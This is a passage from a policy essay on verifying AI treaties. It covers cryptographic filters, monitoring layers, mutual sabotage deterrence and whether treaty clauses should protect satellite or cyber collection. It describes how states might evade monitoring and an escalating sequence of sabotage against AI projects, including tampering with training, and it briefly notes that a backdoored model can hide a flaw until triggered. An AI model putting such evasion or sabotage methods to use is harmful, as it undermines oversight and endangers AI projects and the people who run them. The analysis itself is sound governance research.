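Two reports from 2025 describe how such a filter might work. Harack and colleagues, who worked with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose to combine special hardware in each country's data centers with a neutral data center that the parties build and guard together. A check would go roughly as follows:

1. While the inspected state's chips work, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings that fix what the data and code were without revealing them.
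2. The state sends the actual data and code to the neutral data center in encrypted form. The commitments show whether it has swapped or altered anything.
3. The other party sends its own secret tests to the same place, and the computers there run them on the data.
4. Only the result leaves the building, for example that the run stayed below the limit.

The commitments could come from security features already present in some leading AI chips or from new devices attached to the network that connects the chips. Either way, the parties would have to inspect the hardware together and monitor it continuously, because otherwise the owner could route work around it. Harack and colleagues chose difficult assumptions: that states can split training among small data centers, that algorithms improve quickly, and that militaries use AI for secret work that treaties will also cover.

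*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes an approach that relies less on any single system. It uses six layers of monitoring for activities that involve thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat without risking detection.

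| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | A state may not trust the chip's supplier | A state could probably get around it until research advances |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare traffic between chips with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Same |
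| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers | Same |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are | Needs little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well | Needs little preparation |
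| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals collection | Third parties can't easily check the findings | States can already do it alone |

Harack and colleagues want intelligence agencies mainly to check that declarations are complete. They doubt that even successful hacking would give a state reliable, continuous access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centers. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as a full layer that could help with every part of verification, but they count satellite images only as a supplement. Most of the intelligence they expect would therefore come from spies, intercepts and cyber operations, which have a weaker claim to protection under the SALT wording than satellites do.

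Neither design is ready, and Harack and colleagues list both the neutral data center and the network hardware as subjects for further research. They judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They think engineers might design, build and install some devices outside the chips within months, whereas new features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. The shorter estimate covers installation and is little evidence of whether the devices would withstand a determined state. A government that wanted an agreement next year would have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers and its own intelligence agencies.

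### What a filter leaves open

Even a good filter works only on data that passes through it. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose the method least likely to get it caught. If monitoring would expose a false report about a declared cluster 95 percent of the time but a hidden cluster only 30 percent of the time, the cheater will build a hidden cluster. Raising the detection rate for false reports to 99 percent would achieve almost nothing. Agreed monitoring can narrow this gap by requiring owners to register their chips and letting inspectors confirm that the chips are still in place, but it cannot account for chips that nobody registered, such as those already smuggled into China.

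A filter also cannot control what foreign agencies learn elsewhere, as Daley acknowledges. A daily yes-or-no certificate carries one bit, so a year of them carries 365 bits, far too few to reconstruct a model with billions of weights. But if each certificate also shows when a laboratory began a large run, analysts could combine the dates with satellite images, power use and job advertisements to work out the laboratory's schedule. The designs would therefore probably protect model weights much better than they would protect plans.

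The neutral data center would also be an attractive target. Coe and Vaynman note that a third-party monitor could in theory remove the conflict between transparency and security, since it would see everything and report only whether a state was complying. The UN inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be such a monitor, but the CIA penetrated them. Joint construction and joint guards would make the neutral data center harder to penetrate than a team of inspectors, but each government would still have to believe the other had not found a way in.

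Supporters of the SALT formula can cite the same research in reply. Vaynman and Volpe found eight cases in which states limited a technology and relied on national intelligence alone to check compliance. One was the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, whose parties relied on spies and newspapers to detect battleships under construction. This kind of monitoring does not require new hardware, a neutral building, or a state to open its facilities to a rival. But Vaynman and Volpe think it worked because warships were easy to tell from merchant ships. The precedent therefore supports using national intelligence to find large clusters, but offers little support for using it to learn what they are computing.

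It is easier to combine the two approaches than to choose between them. The MIRI draft includes challenge inspections alongside its SALT clauses, and its lead drafter, Aaron Scher, is also one of the many co-authors of the Oxford report. That report's design relies on foreign intelligence to find undeclared sites. A state that could freely jam satellites and disguise buildings would defeat part of that design, so supporters of agreed monitoring have a reason to want the SALT clauses too. The inspected state, however, would want a filter because it keeps schedules and weaknesses private, and the clauses would protect some of the foreign sensors that could help a rival work them out.

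## The case against protecting foreign monitoring at all

Supporters of the SALT clauses and supporters of agreed monitoring both want a treaty that limits AI, but differ mainly over how to check compliance. Other writers see no need for such clauses. Arms control skeptics think governments could not verify any limit on AI, so a treaty would contain nothing they could usefully check by satellite. Some deterrence advocates expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, which requires good intelligence on those rivals but not necessarily a treaty.

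### Rejecting AI arms control

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that governments misunderstand AI when they treat it like missiles, as something to count and cap. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They point out that a single model can do legal work, phishing and protein design within one day, while an inspector would see the same equipment the whole time. States compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity. Dodge and Hochberg think inspections and ceilings would work for none of these, and that the requirement for visibility is "impossible to meet with AI."

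Dodge and Hochberg also expect compliance to be one-sided. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They see the same pattern in Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and in the Soviet Union's compliance record. In their view, a treaty would favor China even if both sides complied, because China is behind in chips and leading models and gains from anything that slows the leader. They want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and cloud access for as long as it and its allies control the supply. They cite estimates that this control will erode over five to ten years.

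This case builds on an older argument by the strategist Colin Gray in his 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*. Dodge and Hochberg take from it the thesis that meaningful limits between strategic adversaries are politically impossible. Gray saw a paradox in arms control. The hostility that makes two states need an agreement also prevents them from reaching a useful one, while friendly states could agree easily but have little to fear from each other.

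The history of the SALT clauses only partly fits Gray's thesis. The ABM Treaty and SALT II show that hostile rivals can agree to allow each other's monitoring. Gray's defenders could reply that the early treaties limited too little to matter, since the 1972 freeze on launchers left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile. The INF Treaty and START I made real cuts, but relations were already improving by then. If Gray is right, the limits in an AI agreement will be hard to negotiate, while the monitoring clauses will be easy to negotiate but worth little.

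### Hidden uses and visible buildings

The phishing example shows that outsiders can't tell what a state is doing with a trained model, so an agreement banning AI cyberweapons would probably fail. But outsiders don't need to know this to check a ceiling on training, which limits the amount of computing whatever its purpose, or a duty to declare large clusters, which covers only where the chips are. Similarly, the negotiators of 1972 counted silos because they could not count missiles stored in sheds.

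Deterrence advocates, who are no friendlier to China than the skeptics, disagree with them about visibility. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say that satellites can easily spot large undeclared data centers. That is plausible for clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but not for much smaller ones, as the ratings by Scher and colleagues suggest. The skeptics are right that uses and small clusters are hard to detect, but wrong about large clusters. Even at a known site, confirming prohibited training requires evidence from inside the building.

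Dodge and Hochberg make little effort to draw these distinctions. They explain in a note that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing the claims about visibility, which they then edited. The section does not discuss the monitoring methods researchers have proposed.

Their own remedy also depends on tracking hardware. They complain that export controls leak, and cite three men whom Singapore charged in February 2025 with misrepresenting where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. To close such routes, American officials would have to find out where the chips ended up, as a treaty inspector would. With no treaty, China can hide the chips without breaking any promise. They also describe at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Satellites would not help there, because the chips sit in someone else's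 data center, which would look normal.

The objection that only one side would comply is stronger against a concealment ban than against a non-interference clause, because a disguised building is harder to notice than jamming. An American company that disguised a data center would run a greater risk of leaks and lawsuits than a Chinese company acting on government orders.

The United States is already easier to monitor than China. Jason Ross Arnold notes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that security at American laboratories is lax and that China's political system gives its counterintelligence services much more freedom to act. Leaving concealment unregulated preserves China's advantage. A ban on concealment would require China to give up more than the United States, provided the United States could detect violations.

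Dodge and Hochberg write that in the Versailles case, the other powers knew about Germany's violations but lacked the will to respond. Better monitoring would not have helped. Likewise, the satellites protected by the SALT clauses can supply evidence of cheating, but they cannot make any government act on it.

### Deterrence through sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Schmidt was chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In their view, a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. Knowing this, each state would hesitate to seek such control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable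 a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

The sabotage they describe escalates in steps:

1. Intelligence agencies learn the details of a rival's project, so that they know what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly tamper with the training, so that the model turns out badly.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the cooling systems or the power supply.
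4. If all this fails, leaders may consider military strikes on the data centers.

Espionage thus has two jobs, to show whether a project is dangerous and to prepare the attack on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency, including inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone and don't attack data centers that merely serve consumers. They recommend building large data centers in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people and would be less likely to start a wider war. They also suggest that rivals could agree not to fortify their sites, and they advise against trying to make AI projects secure against another superpower. These proposals resemble an anti-concealment clause, but they are meant to keep projects open to attack as well as to inspection.

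In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that minimal forms of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) need no new treaties, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect states to start with their own spies and hackers and move toward international verification later. Only the minimal forms would leave both spying and hiding unregulated.

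Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter states. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observe that a state that halts its project loses it, just as it would if a rival sabotaged it. The state therefore has little more to lose by continuing than by stopping, and even a modest chance of avoiding sabotage could make continuing worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that continued would have to spend heavily on defenses, which would slow it down and expose its intentions. This is a fair answer for a state whose rivals are watching it closely, but a state that can hide its project has less to defend against and exposes less.

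Timing is another difficulty. The clearest red line the advocates offer is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence assumes rivals can detect some level of progress while there is still time to interrupt it. He thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that rivals could set earlier red lines if they had enough transparency to enforce them.

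Chip counts may also mislead the monitoring government. Arnold cites R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had let the company train it with much less hardware than American laboratories used. A government watching only buildings could miss an advance like that. It could also see chips that China had bought for a national cloud service, mistake them for a secret project, and attack it.

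It is unclear whether any government would carry out the threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that cyberattacks would probably not be enough, and that China or the United States would be unlikely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford questions whether either country could get far enough ahead to dominate the other, since they are probably only months apart.

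In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are personal judgments, but they suggest that even a sympathetic reader should not count on sabotage as the only restraint.

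### Why a host might refuse protection

Information that helps verify a site can also help an attacker, which is a problem for a non-interference clause. A thermal image that confirms a declared data center is running may also show where its cooling equipment is. If foreign governments openly plan to sabotage AI projects, the host has a reason to jam their sensors even if it complies with every limit.

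Whether a compliant host should accept monitoring depends on two effects that pull in opposite directions. Monitoring can reassure the rival, which makes an attack less likely, but it can also make an attack more likely to succeed. The host is safer with monitoring if

a₁ × s₁ < a₀ × s₀

where a is the chance that the rival attacks, s is the chance that an attack works, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without monitoring. Suppose that without monitoring the rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking and a 40 percent chance of success. The host then faces a 4 percent risk of losing the site. If monitoring raises the chance of success to 60 percent, the host gains only if reassurance cuts the chance of an attack below about 6.7 percent.

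Foreign monitoring does not reassure a host that is secretly breaking the agreement, since better monitoring would expose it. An honest host may also refuse to protect monitoring if it fears an attack for reasons unrelated to AI. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the United States might want to strike Chinese data centers whether or not China had complied with a treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that the IAEA had been inspecting, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran had other grievances against the inspectors, but a government deciding whether to open its data centers to inspectors would remember that inspected sites were bombed.

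How much monitoring adds to the danger depends on the method. Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites, and a missile needs little more than coordinates, so a promise not to jam satellites would add only modestly to what an attacker already knew. Access to a data center's network is far more dangerous, because a hacker who can read the records of a training run may also be able to corrupt the run, and the host cannot be sure which the hacker intends. Arnold adds that a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the research as well. A government that thought some cyber intrusion was lawful would still have good reason to exclude it from a clause protecting satellites.

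The superpowers could let each other photograph their missile silos partly because each side also had missiles at sea that could survive a first strike and retaliate. A single data center has no such backup, and MAIM requires it to stay vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says its security would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to see and sabotage the project. The host decides how well to protect its own site, and it has a strong reason to make it more secure than that.

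RAND researchers have proposed resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. A country that could keep operating after losing a data center would have less to fear from foreign satellites, so resilience could make a non-interference clause easier to accept. Resilience would also weaken the threat on which MAIM depends, and some ways of protecting a site from attack hide it as well.

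### Can deterrence survive hiding?

Deterrence advocates have their own reasons to want a ban on concealment. A state threatening sabotage has to decide what to do about a site it cannot see into. In simple terms, it should attack if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the site houses a superintelligence project, L is the harm it expects if it leaves such a project alone, and C is the cost of attacking, including any war that follows. If it thinks L is ten times C, it attacks once p exceeds 10 percent.

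In the earlier invented example, when there was no concealment ban, a state with a covered building had only about a 7 percent chance of having a secret project. A government with a 10 percent threshold for attacking would hold back, and a state with a secret project could hide among the honest ones. A more frightened government, with a 5 percent threshold, would attack and would be wrong about 93 percent of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues want neither outcome. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states into early or mistaken attacks, though they attribute this to the race for superintelligence in general and not to MAIM. Delaney thinks verification would be crucial to whether such a standoff lasted.

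If honest states mostly obeyed a concealment ban, the same chance would rise to about 32 percent. That is above the 10 percent threshold, so hiding would no longer shelter a secret project. But about two times in three, an attack would still hit an innocent state, such as one that had covered a roof to keep out spies. A concealment ban therefore makes deterrence work better only if there is a step between suspicion and attack, such as a challenge inspection or talks in a private body like the Standing Consultative Commission.

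## Which kinds of collection a clause could protect, from satellites to cyber intrusion

A non-interference clause protects "national technical means," so its reach depends on what that term covers. The definition hardly mattered in 1972, because the satellites, radars and listening stations that monitored missiles all worked from outside the other side's territory. An intelligence agency monitoring a foreign data center has more options, but some require breaking into a computer network or recruiting someone who works there.

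*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to sort these options, describes ten ways to detect unauthorized data centers or training runs. It classifies five as national technical means because a government can use them without the suspected state's approval: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. This category is much wider than in the SALT treaties, where it concerned equipment. Hacking is not on the list, although the paper mentions that a government could obtain power grid data through espionage.

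Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add spies, cyber operations, surveillance of communications, tracking of specialists, and sensors that detect underground construction to earlier lists. They group these under "national intelligence operations," which is a more accurate label. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, then asked how small a facility could be before each method stopped working. They also note that satellites need nobody's permission, but aircraft need access to airspace and power monitoring needs a cooperative utility. Energy monitoring is therefore less unilateral than the 2024 classification implies.

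The table lists the methods roughly in order of how far they reach into the other country.

| Method | What it shows about a data center | What else it reveals | Did a Cold War treaty cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical and thermal satellites | Construction, cooling equipment, whether the site is running | Site layout and anything nearby | Yes, from 1972 |
| Power and grid data | An upper limit on the computing done | Other industries' activity, weak points in the grid | Only what satellites could see |
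| Trade and financial records | Who bought chips, and roughly how many | Suppliers, prices, military purchases | No |
| Signals interception | What staff and officials tell each other | Diplomatic, military and private conversations | Plausibly, for radio signals from missile tests |
| Reading data inside networks | Which chips ran which jobs, and for how long | Research plans, code, model weights | No |
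| Planted devices | Continuous readings of power or network traffic | Whatever else passes the device | Only sensors that the host had accepted |
| Human sources | The purpose of a project, hidden sites | Anything the person knows | No |

### What each method would show

Satellites have the best claim to protection, and they work well on large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which found every data center in its sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. The difference comes from cooling. A site with 10,000 chips can fit into 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers, which only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or hospital. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies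 may do better than the classifier.

Thermal images add evidence that a site is operating. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data center's temperature may vary little over the day because its chips run constantly. But water can hide the heat, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that thermal detection would probably work only for operating sites in very shallow or calm water. Satellites also cannot easily distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers.

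Power readings come closer to measuring the computing itself, because they set an upper limit on it:

total FLOP ≤ energy used × operations per unit of energy

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, which is 864 billion joules a day. If the chips run at half their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they perform about 5 × 10^11 operations per joule. The site can do at most about 4.3 × 10^23 operations a day, so it would need a little over two days to reach the 10^24 ceiling in the MIRI draft. But the electricity meter would show much the same reading if the chips spent those two days answering customers' questions. The estimate also goes out of date. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips become about 1.6 times as efficient each year, so after two years the same electricity could support more than 2.5 times as much computing.

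Electricity readings are harder to collect than to interpret. Satellites can see power lines and substations, but consumption figures come from a utility, a spy or a hidden meter. Steady demand alone is also a weak clue. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, which also draw power steadily. A state could avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart point out that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to the low hundreds of megawatts, whereas 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts.

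Trade and financial records are more useful for identifying who owns AI chips than for locating the buildings that house them. The research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But the facilities it has identified hold only 15 percent of the total, partly because it looked only for large ones. A non-interference clause would do little to protect this method, since exporters and banks outside the suspected state hold many of the records. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could still mislead investigators with shell companies or use chips made at home. Neither involves jamming equipment, so rules on declaring chip sales would be a better remedy.

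Listening stations were part of the Cold War system, but they raise the first question about how much an AI clause should protect. SALT II restricted the ways a party could deny the other side the telemetry from its missile tests, which makes sense only if both sides expected to intercept the signals. A training run broadcasts almost nothing because its data moves through cables inside a building, so interception would mainly capture calls and messages among engineers, suppliers and officials. These might reveal a secret project, but a promise not to interfere with their interception would go far beyond anything in SALT II.

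Reading data inside a network could reveal information that satellites cannot collect. The software that assigns work to chips records which chips ran a job and for how long, and an analyst could use those records to estimate the size of a training run. Other computers on the same network may hold research plans, code and the model's weights. SALT and its successor treaties do not mention this kind of access.

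Planted devices pose a similar problem. Wasil and colleagues propose devices that measure activity on the power grid, but do not say who would install them. A meter installed with the host's consent is agreed monitoring, like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. Installing the same meter in secret is espionage, and an engineer who finds it cannot be sure that it only measures electricity.

Human sources can explain what a project is for, which no sensor can do reliably. Scher and Thiergart think that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or chip production, so agencies could also watch where those people work. But a promise not to interfere with human sources would amount to a promise not to catch spies, which no government is likely to make. The MIRI draft's whistleblower rules protect people who come forward, but not the foreign officers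 who might have recruited them.

### What the lawfulness test lets in

SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), has an article with eight definitions that names the bombers that count as heavy and sets the minimum range of a cruise missile, but leaves national technical means undefined. The most likely explanation is secrecy about photographic satellites. With a list of these means, each side would also have known what to hide from, and the list would have gone out of date as sensors improved.

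The SALT texts limit protection to collection "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law" but do not otherwise define what is protected. Satellite collection easily meets this test, but whether hacking does depends on how one reads the phrase.

On a permissive reading, a collection method qualifies for protection unless it breaks a principle that states generally recognize. States disagree about whether reading data on a foreign network breaks any such principle, so hacking only to read data would qualify. On a strict reading, states must generally accept a method for it to qualify, and they do not generally accept hacking. The SALT texts do not settle which reading is right, and the negotiators did not need to choose while the main collection systems were satellites.

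The traditional view is that peacetime espionage does not in itself violate international law, though almost every state punishes it under domestic law. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026), a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan, describes how governments now disagree about whether this holds for cyber espionage. The last column of the table applies the positions he describes to a SALT-style clause whose definition includes cyber collection.

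| Position | When a cyber intrusion violates sovereignty | Would the clause protect an intruder who only reads? |
|---|---|---|
| France, the African Union, Austria | Whenever a state enters a foreign system without authorization | No |
| Japan and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations | If it causes damage or loss of function, or interferes with inherently governmental functions | Probably |
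| United Kingdom | No such rule has yet become established; other rules forbid coercive intervention | Probably |
| United States | A cyber operation may break international law "in certain circumstances" | Unclear |

China has called for "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, but many governments and experts rank it among the most active intruders into foreign networks. In 2015 American officials suspected it of taking the background-check records of more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Kurosaki argues that such intrusions do not weaken the rule against them as long as China denies them and does not claim a right to carry them out. If so, China could sign a clause with the SALT wording, deny its own intrusions, and argue that the clause does not protect American hackers. The United States could read the same clause as protecting its hackers, since it has never committed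 itself to a rule against such intrusions.

Kurosaki thinks customary law appears to be moving toward a ban on all unauthorized access. The African Union's position represents 55 states, and governments with valuable AI models now have their own reasons to want a ban. But this is mainly evidence of what governments say, and he acknowledges that majority support is not enough to create customary law, which also requires consistent practice, especially by the states most affected. The countries with the strongest cyber forces still break into each other's systems. For now, an AI agreement that relied on general law to decide whether unauthorized access is legal would depend on law that its main parties dispute.

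Because the CTBT refers to "respect for the sovereignty of States", a government could hardly argue that sovereignty was irrelevant to its hacking, although it could still argue that merely reading data shows no disrespect for sovereignty. The American view that the phrase changed nothing was reasonable for seismic and satellite monitoring, but the phrase could matter a great deal for cyber collection. Scher and colleagues cite the CTBT as a precedent, but their draft follows the ABM Treaty's wording and does not mention sovereignty.

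### The draft that lists "cyber"

The MIRI draft also differs from the SALT texts by defining national technical means. The definition includes "satellite, aerial, cyber, signals, imagery (including thermal), and other remote-sensing capabilities" that parties use for verification consistent with the agreement. Article II of the annotated treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website has the same wording. Neither text defines "cyber", which could cover anything from collecting public web pages to entering a laboratory's internal network.

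Scher and colleagues may not have intended such a large change. When they explain their precedents, they describe national technical means as satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing, and don't mention cyber. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the detection methods in eight proposals and did not credit the draft with cyber or signals intelligence. They credited only the RAND report by Baker and colleagues and the proposal by Scher and Thiergart.

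The draft's non-interference promise protects hacking only if it is lawful, but its ban on concealment has no lawfulness test. Like the SALT text, the ban forbids deliberate concealment that impedes verification by national technical means. If those means include hacking, a party could argue that hiding records from hackers breaks the agreement, even if the hacking is illegal. SALT II's definition of deliberate concealment required an intent to hinder verification, so it would exclude a firewall meant to stop thieves. The draft has no equivalent definition.

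The case for including cyber collection is serious, because satellites cannot measure what chips do. Intrusion might also help find small clusters, since a purchasing department's email could mention a site that satellites would miss. If the agreement recognized read-only access, a host country that discovered an intruder might be slower to assume that an attack had begun.

The host may be unable to tell whether an intruder is reading job records, stealing a model or tampering with one. It could sometimes distinguish theft of a whole model from inspection of the records by measuring outgoing traffic carefully. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies two terabytes, whereas a day's job records might take up a few megabytes. The host could not detect tampering this way, because an intruder needs to send in only a few commands. Kurosaki cites research showing that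 a model with a hidden flaw can behave normally until a particular trigger appears. The host might therefore not discover the damage for months. The MIRI draft adds to the ambiguity by permitting cyber sabotage, because access gained for verification could also be used for sabotage.

If a clause protected hacking, routine network defense could also count as interference. Jamming a satellite is an act against another country's equipment, but a hacker's access exists inside the host's own computers, and the host ends it whenever it changes a password, repairs a flaw or replaces a server. A government more willing to call espionage lawful would therefore have less freedom under such a clause to defend its own networks.

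A clause protecting cyber intrusion would also be hard for the injured party to enforce. A government whose satellite was blinded could complain in the Standing Consultative Commission without revealing much, because the other side already knew about the satellite. A government that complained about losing access to a data center would have to admit to the hack and might reveal which flaw it had used, so it would probably say nothing and look for another way in.

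### Three ways to word the definition

Negotiators could follow the MIRI draft and list cyber among the protected means. To be workable, the clause would have to cover only reading data and leave hosts free to repair their systems and expel intruders. But with that exception, it would protect almost nothing. Without it, American and Chinese laboratories would have to tolerate hackers from each other's governments, which neither government is likely to accept. The United States has treated model weights as a matter of national security, and in January 2025 it placed export controls on the most advanced ones. Kurosaki notes that the government rescinded the rule four months later, but he takes the rule as an official judgment that the spread of weights matters.

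A second approach is to exclude cyber access expressly, with a sentence such as "National technical means do not include access to computers or networks in another party's territory without that party's consent." Hosts could then defend their networks without fear of breaching the agreement. The exclusion would not outlaw hacking, so intelligence agencies would presumably continue, and their findings could still be useful. The MIRI draft does not require the evidence for a challenge inspection to come from national technical means, so a government could use a hacked document to choose a site, then let inspectors establish the facts openly. An agreement that accepted only evidence from protected sources would prevent this.

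The exclusion would still leave it unclear whether the clause protects spies, hidden meters and taps on power lines. A third wording would avoid that by protecting only collection from outside the territory, such as by satellite cameras, thermal sensors, and antennas or aircraft beyond the border. Limiting it to "passive" collection would leave out radar, which works by sending out a signal and was among the technical means of the Cold War. The clause might instead read: "National technical means are systems that collect information without entering another party's territory, airspace or computer networks." Some hard cases would remain, such as a tap on an undersea cable in international waters or a copy of Chinese records on an American company's servers, but these are narrower disputes than whether the clause protects hacking in general.

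With that correction, the third wording looks like the best of the three. It protects the collection that is easiest to defend in law and works best on large undeclared sites, and it doesn't limit a host's right to secure its own network. However, it would do little to help measure what the chips at a known site are doing.

How much that drawback matters depends on what else the agreement contains. Supporters of the SALT clauses who share the assumptions of Scher and colleagues, whose draft lets either superpower block inspections of its own territory, have the strongest reason to list cyber intrusion as a protected method. If China refuses inspectors, hacking may be the United States' only way to get records of chip use. Supporters of agreed monitoring would rather get those records through a filter that both sides had tested, because a hacker sees the raw data and can keep all of it, which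 the filter is meant to prevent.

Deterrence advocates need intelligence from inside foreign projects, but they gain little from a promise to protect its collection. Their threat of sabotage depends partly on access that the host does not know about, and a rule that let hackers only read data would weaken that threat. They would prefer an agreement that does not mention hacking to any of the three wordings. Arms control skeptics reject the whole agreement, and a clause that appeared to protect Chinese hacking of American laboratories would give them an effective argument against ratifying it.

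A test between two allied governments could settle part of the dispute. One side's hackers would enter the other's data center, with permission only to read, and estimate the size of the largest training run. The hosts, knowing only that someone had entered, would have to judge whether the intruder was measuring, stealing or tampering. Cyber collection would deserve more consideration if the estimates were much better than those from agreed sensors and the hosts rarely mistook reading for an attack. If the hosts often guessed wrong, adding cyber intrusion to the clause's list of protected methods would make a crisis more likely.

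The legal dispute depends more on what the United States and China are willing to declare. If both publicly declared that any unauthorized access violates sovereignty, hacking would fail the lawfulness test regardless of the definition. They would at least interpret the draft's wording the same way if both accepted that merely reading data is lawful.

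## Encrypted missile telemetry under SALT II and encrypted AI workloads

A state that encrypts its signals can make another country's recordings of them useless without interfering with that country's antennas. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about Soviet encryption of telemetry, the measurements that missiles radio to the ground during test flights. SALT II included a rule on when a party could encrypt telemetry. *Cryptology Goes Public* (Kahn, 1979) describes this as perhaps the first time governments had made codes and ciphers the subject of a formal agreement. AI companies encrypt nearly everything they handle, so the drafters of an AI agreement would have to decide when encryption counts as concealment.

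### What telemetry revealed

Engineers rarely recovered a test missile intact, so they depended on its telemetry, which American listening posts and satellites also picked up.

Several SALT II limits depended on facts that photographs could not show. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of light intercontinental missile. According to the treaty text from FAS, a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent from that of missiles already tested. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile, and throw-weight is the weight of its payload, including the warheads, the devices that aim and release them, and any decoys. The treaty also limited existing types to the largest number of warheads each had already carried in tests, and the new type to ten. During the new type's development, each of its weights and dimensions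 could vary by no more than 10 percent over twelve consecutive launches, so American analysts needed good measurements from one test after another.

Telemetry helped with the weights. In Robinson (1979), *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, an American official explains that without data on fuel flow, it would be hard to work out a missile's range, throw-weight or launch-weight. If we ignore air resistance, the calculation is roughly

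mass = (fuel burned per second × exhaust speed) / accelerometer reading

Suppose a missile burns 1,500 kilograms of fuel a second, the exhaust leaves at 3,000 meters per second, and the accelerometer reads 22.5 meters per second squared. The missile then weighs 200 metric tons. If encryption hides the fuel flow and analysts can only estimate it to within 10 percent, their estimate of the weight is also off by up to 10 percent, which is twice the difference that separated a permitted modification from a prohibited new missile.

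American analysts had other sources too. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio, describes radars that tracked each missile's path, infrared sensors that detected its exhaust, and ships near the impact area that could detect tests of multiple warheads. It argues that checking compliance with a treaty requires less information than military intelligence does. For example, war planners wanted to know how accurate Soviet missiles were, but SALT II did not limit accuracy. According to Robinson, Soviet negotiators cited accuracy as an example of data they should be free to encrypt. The request was reasonable, but it meant that a rule on encryption had to separate measurements relevant to the treaty from the rest.

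### The bargain of December 1978

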